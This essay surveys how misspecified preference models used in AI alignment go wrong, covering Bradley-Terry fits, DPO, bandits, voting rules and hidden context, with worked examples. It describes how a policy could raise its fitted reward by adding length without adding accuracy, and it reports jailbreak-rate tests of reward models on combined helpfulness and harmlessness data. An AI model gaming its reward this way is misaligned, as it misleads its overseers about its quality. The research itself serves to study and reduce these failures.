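The win rates are σ(1) and σ(2/4), so the fitted weights are 1 and 0.5. The model therefore wrongly ranks the polite answer above the accurate one. It still reproduces every observed frequency exactly, so the KL divergence that the fit minimizes is zero, and no test of fit on these comparisons can detect the error. With 10,000 comparisons of each kind, the difference between the two weights would be 16 standard errors from zero, in the wrong direction.

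Weights of 1 and 0.5 explain everything the annotators did, but they differ from the true weights of 1 and 2 in what they predict when annotators compare the two answers directly. With four times the usual noise, annotators would prefer the accurate answer 56% of the time, while the fitted model predicts 38%. Adding such comparisons would expose the error, but it would not automatically correct the ranking. If each answer were compared with the baseline equally often, direct comparisons would have to make up more than about 30% of the data before the fit ranked the accurate answer first.

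Elliptically distributed feature differences don't guarantee a correct ranking either, because Li and Duan's proof requires the outcome to depend on the features only through the utility gap.

Guggisberg (2018), in *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, simulated choices with noise that varied between individuals, then fitted a model that ignored the variation. In one setting with three options and 500 people, the model estimated true weights of −2 and 1 as −0.87 and 0.87, so two features appeared to matter equally when one mattered twice as much as the other. With 500 or more people and moderate or strong variation in noise, 80% confidence intervals almost never contained the true first weight, and robust standard errors didn't help. When Guggisberg fitted a model that estimated the variation in noise, the intervals contained the true value close to 80% of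 the time.

Guggisberg also proves that the fitted weights have the right signs under fairly mild conditions. The signs are also right in the example with polite and accurate answers. Correct signs are enough to show that people value accuracy, but ranking an accurate answer against a polite one requires the relative sizes of the weights.

Differences in reliability between annotators can be less harmful. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes *CrowdBT* and similar models, which estimate a separate reliability for each annotator. If every annotator sees a random selection of pairs, ignoring these differences only averages several logistic curves into one that isn't logistic, which is again a wrong link. But if the careful annotators handle all the medical questions and the careless ones the poetry, the noise depends on the features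 of the comparison.

### Plackett-Luce as a race

Nagpal (2025) shows in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* that the Plackett-Luce likelihood for rankings of several candidates has the same formula as the partial likelihood of the Cox model, which medical researchers use to study survival times. This gives another way to see what the noise model rules out.

We can think of a ranking as a race in which each candidate finishes at a random time and the earliest finisher ranks first. A candidate's *hazard* at time t is the rate at which it finishes, given that it hasn't finished yet. The Cox model assumes that

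hazard of y at time t = λ₀(t) exp(r(x, y)),

where λ₀(t) is a baseline that all candidates share. At any moment, the probability that y is the next to finish is its hazard divided by the total hazard of the candidates still running. The baseline cancels, which leaves the Plackett-Luce formula.

The baseline hazard can have any shape, so this derivation doesn't require extreme value noise on any particular scale. But the ratio between two candidates' hazards must stay the same throughout the race, so a candidate can't be more likely than its rival both to finish very early and to finish very late. If finishing early stands for high quality, the model can't represent a candidate that is often brilliant and often terrible alongside a rival that is reliably average.

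The table gives an invented example of three robot policies, with scores from 1 to 5 that vary independently between trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) defines the correct ranking of policies by average performance, and the table follows that definition.

| Policy | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 in every trial | 3.0 |
| Erratic | 5 in 45% of trials, 1 in the rest | 2.8 |
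| Weak | 4 in 10% of trials, 2 in the rest | 2.2 |

The erratic policy wins 45% of its comparisons with each of the others. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the steady and weak policies would therefore have equal utility, but the steady one beats the weak one 90% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted model still ranks the policies correctly. If more than about 64% of comparisons are between the erratic and weak policies, and the other two pairs are equally common, it ranks the weak policy above the erratic one.

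Nagpal is concerned about polarizing topics, where a response can delight some annotators and offend others. Data on such topics are likely to violate the proportional hazards assumption. A correct ranking doesn't require proportional hazards, though. If every candidate has normal noise with the same spread, the hazards aren't proportional, but choice probabilities still depend only on the utility gap, so only the link function is wrong.

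### Near-certain preferences

When people almost always agree on some pairs, a slight change in those probabilities can also greatly change what a model of utility gaps predicts for another pair. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) study this sensitivity in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that i beats j are the odds that i beats k times the odds that k beats j. Suppose k beats j 2% of the time. If the probability that i beats k rises from 98.01% to 99.99%, the predicted probability that i beats j rises from 50% to 99.5%.

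When a preference is nearly certain, a small change in its probability corresponds to a large change in the utility gap. With the logistic curve, raising the probability from 98.01% to 99.99% raises the gap from 3.9 to 9.2. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the same problem affects any smooth, symmetric link that rises from 0 to 1, so replacing the logistic curve with the normal one wouldn't remove it.

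A slightly wrong link also matters most when preferences are nearly certain. If 1% of the annotators' answers were random clicks, the prediction of 99.5% would fall to 83%. Here i would still rank above j, because both were compared with k and random clicks don't change which does better against it. The earlier reversal required feature differences of different sizes.

To see whether trained language models are this sensitive, Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on artificial preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time, and no example compared the first with the third. The rate at which the second beat the third ranged from 0% to 100% across datasets. The trained model's preferences sometimes swung from near 0% to near 100% after a fairly small change in the data. But some of these swings happened where the theory does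 not predict high sensitivity, and the researchers suspect that biases in the model and training difficulties played a part.

They also prove that Plackett-Luce models of three or more candidates are sensitive over a smaller range of probabilities, and suggest collecting longer rankings. But the proof is about the probability of a complete ranking. Predictions for pairs still follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so they remain just as sensitive to near-certain preferences.

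## What happens when utility is not linear in the chosen features?

Suppose the noise is logistic and everyone shares one utility function, but that function is not a weighted sum of the chosen features. The analyst may have left out something people care about. A feature may matter only above or below some level (a *threshold*), or the value of one feature may depend on another (an *interaction*). Each of these problems distorts the weights differently and needs a different fix.

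### A missing feature that goes with an included one

Suppose annotators care about an answer's length and its accuracy, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, but the analyst records only length. For a given pair, let z₁ be the difference in length and z₂ the difference in accuracy. If longer answers tend to be more accurate, we can write z₂ = δz₁ + v, where δ is the average gain in accuracy per unit of length and v is the remaining variation. We assume that v is independent of z₁ and symmetric around zero. The utility gap is then

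θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ = (θ₁ + θ₂δ)z₁ + θ₂v.

The weight on length therefore includes an extra term, θ₂δ, for the accuracy that comes with length. The term θ₂v acts as extra noise, which pulls the fitted weight towards zero but can't change its sign. Apart from this shrinkage, the weight on length is too high if θ₂ and δ have the same sign and too low if they have opposite signs. If δ is zero, only the shrinkage remains, and the problem reduces to a wrong link function.

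Suppose people slightly dislike length (θ₁ = −0.5) and value accuracy (θ₂ = 2). In every pair, one answer is one unit longer than the other and, on average, 0.5 units more accurate.

| Accuracy of the longer answer | Share of pairs | Its utility lead | How often it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 higher | 50% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 0.5 lower | 50% | −1.5 | 18% |

The longer answer wins 55% of the time overall, so the fitted weight converges to 0.21. The true weight is −0.5, so the fitted weight has the wrong sign, and more comparisons of this kind only make the analyst more certain of that wrong sign.

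The model still predicts these comparisons correctly because length is correlated with accuracy in them. But if a developer trains a policy on the fitted utility, the policy can raise its score by adding words without adding accuracy, and each extra unit of length then lowers the true utility by 0.5. When two answers are equally accurate, people prefer the longer one 38% of the time, but the model predicts 55%. The analyst can fix this by recording accuracy, or by collecting pairs that differ in length but not in accuracy.

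### Thresholds and interactions in people's reasoning

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each person judged three pairs of patients and explained their choices. The patient descriptions listed six features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependents and the time on the waiting list. Ten people used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

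Three people considered whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many. A linear model has to assign the same utility gap between none and one as between one and two, so the fitted weight is a compromise between the true effect of the first dependent and the zero effect of the second. Four people counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years, the range the interviewers had given as the average life expectancy on dialysis.

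An analyst who knows where the threshold lies can add a yes-or-no feature for it. To capture interactions, the analyst has to add products of features. For instance, two people said that dependents matter only when they or the patient are young. Six features have 15 pairwise products, but the 4,096 features of a large reward model have about 8.4 million.

Adding features can't make a utility model fit every rule that Keswani and colleagues recorded. Seven people ignored a feature they cared about when the two patients differed only slightly on it. One looked first at years of life gained and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within four years, and three patients would gain 20, 17 and 14 years and have zero, one and two dependents. This rule ranks the second patient above the first, the third above the second, and the first above the third, a cycle that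 no utility function, linear or otherwise, can reproduce.

The interviews show how people explain their choices, which may differ from how they make them. The researchers did not measure how well a linear model would have predicted those choices. Many participants said that giving each feature a weight best described their approach, although they could only say which weights were larger. A weighted sum might still approximate their judgments well.

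### How badly a weighted sum can fail

Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study how inaccurate such an approximation can be. In their data, an evaluator rates each item from 1 to m on d criteria and also gives it an overall score, rather than comparing items. A hotel guest, for example, rates the rooms, the service and the stay as a whole. Kitch and Shah assume only that the overall score is an *isotonic* function of the criterion ratings, meaning that it never falls when one rating improves and the others stay the same.

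Their first theorem covers models that can transform each criterion separately, include products of any of the transformed criteria, and apply a final curve to the total. Even so, for some isotonic functions, the best such model has a mean squared error above a fixed positive constant, however many criteria there are. Their second theorem concerns ranking with *additive* models, which allow the same transformations but no products. For some isotonic functions, every additive model puts at least a fixed share of all pairs in the wrong order.

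An additive model can't represent some preferences that an isotonic score can. Suppose a reviewer scores papers from 1 to 3 on contribution and soundness, so that (3, 1) means a contribution of 3 and a soundness of 1. The reviewer prefers (1, 2) to (2, 1) and (2, 3) to (3, 2), but also prefers (3, 1) to (1, 3). An isotonic score can fit all three preferences, but in an additive model, adding the inequalities for the first two forces (1, 3) above (3, 1). Rescaling either criterion or applying an increasing function to the total doesn't remove the contradiction.

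The third theorem is about using weights to judge which criterion matters more. Suppose each criterion is either met (1) or not (0), and the scores contain no noise.

| Criteria met | True score | Number of items | Score from the linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Only the first | 0 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Only the second | 0.1 | 40 | 0.2 |

The second criterion is worth slightly more on its own, but least squares without a constant term gives the first a weight of 0.4 and the second 0.2. The criteria are valuable mainly in combination, and many items in the data meet only the second, so the second looks worth little. As with the answers of three lengths, the mix of data reversed the conclusion even though what people value stayed the same.

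Kitch and Shah say the errors in the first two theorems are as bad as random guessing, up to a constant factor. That factor means the actual error can be much smaller than that of a guess. The theorems also concern functions chosen to be as difficult as possible, so they rule out a general guarantee for linear and additive models but don't show how large the errors usually are.

### A model between linear and isotonic

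To avoid choosing between a rigid model and a flexible one, Kitch and Shah fit an isotonic function f and a linear function g together. Their algorithm minimizes

average of (f(x) − y)² + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))²,

where x is the list of criterion scores and y is the overall score. The first term measures how well f fits the data, and the second measures how far f is from linear. An infinite λ gives linear regression, and λ = 0 gives unrestricted isotonic regression. The algorithm tries a range of values on three quarters of the data, keeps the one that best predicts the remaining quarter, and refits on everything. For a combination of criteria that never appeared, it takes the midpoint of the scores that would keep f isotonic. If the chosen λ is infinite, it uses the linear function instead.

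Kitch and Shah prove that when the true function is linear, the algorithm's worst-case error is at most a constant factor larger than that of linear regression. When the function is isotonic but not linear, and every combination has some chance of appearing, the mean squared error still falls to zero at least as fast as N^(−1/d), up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of evaluations and d is the number of criteria. This rate is slow when there are many criteria. Halving the bound takes about four times as much data with two criteria and 64 times as much with six.

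In simulations with two criteria, the algorithm and linear regression did about equally well when the true score was linear. In other simulations, the true score was the lowest of the weighted criteria, so one weakness limited the total. Linear regression's error was then 1.2 times the algorithm's with 50 evaluations. It stopped improving at around 400 evaluations, so by 1,000 its error was more than 13 times the algorithm's.

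Kitch and Shah then tested the method on Tripadvisor hotel reviews, with six criteria and an overall rating from one to five stars. They split each model's squared error into noise and a *reducible* remainder. They estimated the noise as the lowest error that any isotonic function could achieve on the test reviews.

| Reviews | Total error, linear | Total error, new method | Reducible error, linear | Reducible error, new method |
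|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2019 | 0.245 | 0.217 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Business | 0.209 | 0.192 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| Couples | 0.176 | 0.161 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| Families | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.011 |

The new method removed between 54% and 69% of the reducible error. But for the 2019 reviews, noise accounts for 0.204 of the linear model's squared error of 0.245, so the typical error in predicting a guest's rating fell only from 0.49 to 0.47 stars. Kitch and Shah conclude that linear regression may be good enough for predicting individual ratings, while the flexible method is more useful for learning what guests value. In the learned function, one very bad aspect lowers the rating of an otherwise average stay a lot, while raising one aspect from four stars to five adds almost nothing.

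These results suggest that errors in ordinary cases are much smaller than the worst-case theorems allow. The linear model's predictions typically differed from those of the best isotonic function by about 0.2 stars. That difference hardly matters when comparing a good hotel with a bad one, but it could easily change the order of two similar hotels.

Kitch and Shah found a clearer departure from linearity in 75,859 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Raising one criterion's score by a point added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other criteria scored 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they scored 3 or 4. The model predicted held-out reviews worst at the setting of λ that made it fully linear.

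A weighted sum might still rank the papers well. If the rating were a weighted sum passed through a curve that gets steeper, the same extra point would also be worth more for strong papers, but the order would stay the same. Squared error in scores goes up when a model misses the curve, so it can exaggerate the harm to a ranking. The hotel and ICLR data don't show how often a linear model fitted to comparisons would pick the wrong winner.

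### When the policy limits the utility

A language model can itself restrict the utility function when developers train it by direct preference optimization (DPO), without a separate reward model. The method solves the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π ∝ π₀ exp(ηr), for the utility:

r(x, y) = (1/η) log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt.

Training adjusts the policy until these implied utilities fit the comparisons. If the policy could give every response any probability, it could express every utility function. But a language model has far fewer parameters than there are prompt-response pairs, so it can express only some utility functions.

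*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that, under this restriction, the implied utility is approximately linear in the changes to the model's parameters when the policy stays close to π₀. The feature map is the gradient of log π₀(y | x), which measures how much each parameter affects the log-probability of the response. DPO is therefore close to a shared linear utility model, and freezing some of the layers removes features from it.

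The paper's example has three responses with true utilities 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so all three are equally likely at the starting value θ = 0. Any increase in the first response's probability relative to the third's lowers the probability of the second, which is the best response. The table gives the results of DPO with unlimited data and η = 1 for two mixes of comparisons.

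| | Before training | Pairs equally common | 80% between responses 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 (utility 1) | 33% | 21% | 44% |
| Response 2 (utility 2) | 33% | 48% | 24% |
| Response 3 (utility 0) | 33% | 31% | 32% |
| **Average utility** | **1.00** | **1.17** | **0.91** |

In the last column, annotators mostly confirm that response 1 is better than response 3. The policy can fit this preference only by moving probability away from response 2, which makes the policy worse than it was before training. Poor coverage is not the cause, because all three responses start out equally likely and annotators compare every pair.

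Two-stage training avoids this failure if its reward model is flexible enough. A reward model with a separate utility for each response learns the values 1, 2 and 0, up to a constant, from either mix. The second stage then picks the θ that best balances average utility against the penalty. This θ is negative, so the best response becomes more likely.

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds an extra number to the implied utility of each response in the data. These numbers absorb the part of the true utility that the policy can't express. To stop them from absorbing useful information too, the method allows only adjustments that would not change the best policy. In the example, responses 1 and 2 must therefore receive the same adjustment. Adding adjustments of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 to the implied utilities −0.5, 0.5 and 0 then gives exactly 1, 2 and 0. The fit reproduces every choice probability, so the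 mix of comparisons no longer affects the answer. The general proof requires a strong KL penalty.

The method is harder to apply to real datasets because it adds two numbers for every comparison. When the model has many more parameters than there are comparisons, the constraint estimated from the data would usually force all these numbers to zero. For large models, the researchers therefore enforce the constraint only approximately, one batch at a time, and keep the numbers from becoming zero. Their experiments test this looser version, which the proof doesn't directly cover.

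The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions with ten possible answers each. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, it reached 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Two other variants of DPO reached about 32%. The gap was smaller when the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself: DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO reached 52.0%.

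In further tests on smaller models, AuxDPO had a significant advantage when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small add-on to it, as the theory predicts. But AuxDPO's large gain on Llama-3.1-8B came when they trained all of the model's parameters, which is when misspecification should be least severe. The extra numbers may therefore also help in other ways, such as by absorbing noisy labels.

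### Whether a separate reward model helps

The comparison with two-stage training assumes that the reward model learns the true utility. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and compares the two methods with unlimited data, measuring the outcome by true utility minus the KL penalty.

| Reward model can express the true utility | Policy can express the best policy | Result |
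|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training is at least as good, sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same utilities; otherwise either can win |

The three-response example belongs in the second row. If its reward model could express only utilities of the form (α, −α, 0), two-stage training would make the same mistake as DPO. Adding a reward model therefore helps only if it can represent utilities that the policy cannot.

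Shi and colleagues also consider *online* DPO, which collects new comparisons from the policy as it changes. In a case they construct in the last row, online DPO beats both other methods because it changes which pairs the fit concentrates on. In a case from the second row, even a carefully designed way of choosing the new comparisons did not close the gap.

They argue that the second row is more common than the third when the two models are the same size, because a reward model has to score only complete responses, whereas a policy has to choose each token in light of everything that might follow. Their experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) agreed with the theory. Two-stage training did better when they used an accurate reward model and froze half of the policy's layers. Online DPO did better when they limited the reward model and trained the whole policy. They ran each experiment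 only three times.

The two methods can also differ when neither model is misspecified. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only k of d reward features matter. With n comparisons, a reward model can use this sparsity to reach a squared error of order √(k log d / n), but DPO's error is at least of order d/n because its implied utility mixes the reward with the reference policy. More data removes this disadvantage. With 10 relevant features out of 4,096, and ignoring constants, DPO's lower bound exceeds the reward model's upper bound only below about 200,000 comparisons.

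### When utility is almost linear

Suppose the true utility of every candidate is within ε of some weighted sum. Most of the theory about such small errors concerns *linear bandits*, in which an algorithm picks one candidate per round and sees a noisy score of its utility instead of a comparison. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, give an algorithm whose total regret over T rounds is at most of order

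√(dT) + ε√d · T,

up to logarithmic factors. The first term comes from limited data, and its contribution per round shrinks to zero. The second costs up to ε√d in every round, however long the algorithm runs. With 4,096 features and utilities between 0 and 1, an error of just 0.01 could cost 0.64 per round.

The factor √d arises because the algorithm estimates most candidates' utilities by combining measurements of a few others. Each measurement can be off by ε, and these errors can add up. Choosing which candidates to measure with an optimal design limits the amplification to about √d. Lattimore and colleagues contrast this with ordinary prediction, where the average squared error is only of order d/n + ε². A model can therefore predict well on average and still lead to bad choices, because picking the highest estimate favors candidates whose utility the model overestimates.

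No algorithm can avoid this loss in the worst case. Suppose one candidate has a utility of 1 and all the others have a utility of 0. If the candidates' feature lists are nearly at right angles to each other, a linear model can approximate these utilities to within ε, whichever candidate is the good one. The features therefore don't help find the good candidate, and an algorithm has to examine about half the candidates on average. With 4,096 features and ε = 0.2, such feature lists exist for more than 700 million candidates. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) likewise proves that, for some feature maps, the regret of every algorithm grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

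These results allow the error to be as large for the best candidates as for the worst. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, instead limit each candidate's error to a fraction ρ of its shortfall from the best one. The linear model must then be exactly right about the best candidate but can be further off about poor ones. If ρ is at most of order 1/√d, their algorithm's regret returns to order √T, up to factors that don't involve ε. This condition is still strict when there are many features. With 4,096 features, and ignoring constants, the model could misjudge a candidate that is 0.5 worse than the best by only about 0.008.

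Errors that fade quickly also do no lasting harm. In *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli (2026) use this to handle contexts that are correlated from one round to the next. They treat the effect of the correlation as a small deviation from linearity.

Even a large error in estimated utility can be harmless if it doesn't change which candidate ranks first. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) gives an example with two candidates whose utilities are 20 and 18. The model has one feature, which is 3 for the first candidate and 1 for the second. Fitting the model to the first candidate alone gives a weight of about 6.7, fitting it to the second alone gives 18, and fitting it to any mixture of the two gives a weight in between. All of these weights correctly rank the first candidate higher, as any positive weight would,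 even though every linear model misestimates at least one candidate's utility by 8.5 or more, over four times the true gap of 2.

Banerjee and Gopalan prove a general version for d features. The model can be fitted exactly to any set of d candidates whose features determine the weights. If every such fit ranks the truly best candidate first, then so does a least-squares fit to any mixture of the data, and two standard bandit algorithms have regret of order √T.

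By contrast, in the example with three answer lengths, the pairs taken separately give weights with different signs, so the mix of comparisons can change which candidate ranks first.

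## What happens when people do not share one utility?

Suppose every annotator has a clear ranking of the candidates, but the rankings differ. Fitting one shared utility then combines the rankings as an election would, with the likelihood serving as the voting rule.

### Bradley-Terry as a voting rule

Suppose a model uses no features, so each response has its own free utility. Suppose also that 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. All annotators always answer according to their rankings, and each pair comes up equally often.

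| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Total | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 55% | 55% | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 45% | | 100% | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | | 0.45 | −0.99 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. It predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, when B actually wins 45%.

The total in the table is the *Borda count*, from a voting method in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the Bradley-Terry ranking always matches the Borda ranking when all pairs are equally common and each candidate has its own freely fitted utility. The rankings match because the fit reproduces each candidate's overall share of wins. All candidates face the same opponents, so a candidate with a higher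 fitted utility must also have a higher share. Sun and colleagues' classifiers rank responses by the same score, since they estimate how likely a response is to beat a random opponent.

There is a case for B, since nobody ranks it last, while 45% of annotators rank A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this preference for broadly acceptable options may be one reason some language models feel like "the safe average". However, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats a similar result as a defect. In its example, three of five people like blue best, but red wins by seven points to six because the other two rank blue last.

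The match with Borda depends on each pair being compared equally often. If more than about 69% of the comparisons were between A and B, and the other two pairs split the rest equally, the model would rank A first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators can gain by lying, a well-known weakness of the Borda count. If everyone in the 55% group falsely reported the ranking A, C, B, the totals would be 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B, so their favorite, A, would win. A would still win if only slightly more than 35% of all annotators lied this way.

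### Hidden context

Disagreement between people is one case of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the answers but is not an input to the utility model. The annotator's identity is usually hidden. If some annotators judged helpfulness and others safety, the standard each one applied is usually hidden too.

The paper's main illustration is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. To use invented numbers, suppose that 80% of users lose one unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain ten. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2, but 80% of users prefer answers without it, so training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

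More comparisons can't fix this, because they record which option people prefer but not by how much. The 55% and 45% groups from the first example could have either of these sets of utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% group, first case | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 45% group, first case | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **Average, first case** | **5.5** | **2.5** | **0.9** |
| 55% group, second case | 3 | 2 | 0 |
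| 45% group, second case | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| **Average, second case** | **1.7** | **5.6** | **0.9** |

Both cases produce exactly the same comparisons, but A has the highest average utility in the first and B in the second. Any method that uses only the comparisons must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In the first case, the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility in every pair, yet the Bradley-Terry model still ranks B first.

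The Borda count averages rankings instead of utilities. It replaces each person's utility for a candidate with the candidate's position in that person's ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and then averages the positions across people. An intense preference therefore counts for no more than a mild one that gives the same ranking. This hurts the low-income students, but it stops a few people with extreme preferences from deciding the outcome.

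Hidden context can be harmless. If people's departures from the average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every candidate, and that distribution meets a mild condition, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility. The Pell Grant example violates the same-distribution requirement because opinions about the grant are much more spread out than opinions about other content.

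### One reward model trained on two objectives

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context using a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train chatbots. In half of the comparisons, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, and the model trained on both had no input indicating which standard applied.

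They then took *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and paired a safe response to each prompt with a harmful response. The jailbreak rate in the table is the share of pairs in which the reward model gave the harmful response a higher utility. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model agreed with annotators about which of two responses to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

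| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, normal | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distributional, categories | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

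The standard model trained on both halves scored the harmful response higher in a quarter of the pairs. Harmful responses to these prompts are often more "helpful" than a refusal, and the model had no way to determine when avoiding harm should take priority over helpfulness.

The last four rows show the proposed remedy, *distributional preference learning*. It estimates a range of utilities for each response instead of a single number, represented by either a normal distribution or probabilities for a fixed set of values. The cautious score is the 1st percentile of that range, so a response scores badly if even a small part of the data indicates it is bad. Using the cautious score with the second version roughly halved the jailbreak rate compared with the standard model and lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points. Without the cautious score, both versions had higher jailbreak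 rates than the standard model, so the improvement came from the cautious score.

The method can also indicate that something is hidden. With the normal version, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. However, the method treats the utilities of two compared responses as independent draws, although the same person judges both. The theorem about average utilities also applies to it. If the developer has recorded which standard each annotator used, training separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness is a more direct solution.

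### Majority cycles

When people disagree, there may also be no utility that fits the majority's choices. Suppose three people rank three responses from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's are consistent. In social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, this is called a *Condorcet cycle*.

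As with the circular preferences discussed earlier, any ranking that the fit produces comes entirely from an imbalance in the comparisons.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi et al., 2025) cites a result that, even with three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. A long list has many places where a cycle can occur, but a cycle near the bottom does not rule out a best response, because a single response may still beat all the others.

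### Reversing a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers B to C, then B gets the higher Borda count, because anyone who ranks C above some third candidate must also rank B above it. A Bradley-Terry model with free utilities and equal comparisons therefore never reverses a unanimous preference, but a model with linear utility can.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study this problem in a model they call *linear social choice*. Every annotator has a linear utility in the known features, but each has their own weights. The features are therefore adequate for every individual, and the analyst's mistake is to use one weight vector for everyone. They judge the combined ranking by two requirements, or axioms:

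- *Pareto optimality*: if every annotator prefers one candidate to another, the combined ranking does too.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some weight vector produces it, then it is the combined ranking.

They consider every method that chooses the weights θ to minimize

Σ n(a, b) ℓ(θ·φ(b) − θ·φ(a)),

where the sum runs over ordered pairs of candidates, n(a, b) is the number of annotators who prefer a to b, and ℓ is a loss function. Maximum likelihood for the Bradley-Terry model uses ℓ(t) = log(1 + exp(t)). Ge and colleagues prove that a method of this kind fails both requirements if ℓ is convex, never decreases, and falls below ℓ(0) somewhere. This also rules out other common choices, such as the exponential and hinge losses. The failure occurs even when every annotator ranks all the candidates, so neither missing comparisons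 nor unequal ones are to blame.

Their proof uses three candidates and a near-copy of each. The table gives one version with five annotators, three with weights (1, 3) and two with weights (−1, 0).

| Candidate | Features | Utility for the three | Utility for the two | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5.00 | −2.0 | 0.53 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.90 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4.00 | −1.0 | 0.31 |
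| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.90 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

All five annotators prefer c′ to c, but the fitted weights, about 0.22 and 0.09, rank c above c′. This violates Pareto optimality. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because three of the five annotators share the complete ranking a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, which the model could have produced with weights (1, 3).

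Ge and colleagues print the majority's weights as (1, 1), which would rank c above c′, not the ranking they need. A later paper, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026), notes that the proof has an incorrect weight vector but that the theorem still holds. If c′ lies at (−ε, δε), any weights (1, t) with t above 1/δ give the right ranking. In the table, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, so t must be above 2.

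The fitted weights put two almost identical candidates in the wrong order, but the same weights can make larger errors on responses that nobody has compared. A new response with features (−20, 10) has utility 10 for the first group and 20 for the second, so all five annotators would rank it above the six candidates in the table. Its fitted utility is −3.5, which ranks it last.

### Why disagreement causes the reversal

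The model would rank c′ above c only if the second weight were more than twice the first. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) uses an example with one annotator and three candidates to explain why fitting the model doesn't change the weights this way.

If the two free constants are 0.5 and 0.1, the annotator's weights are (0.5, 1), and the candidates are a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−0.1, 0.1). Their utilities are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the annotator ranks them a, c, b. The analyst fits a Bradley-Terry model but requires the weight vector to have length 1. The best fit under that constraint is about (1.00, 0.06), which ranks b above c.

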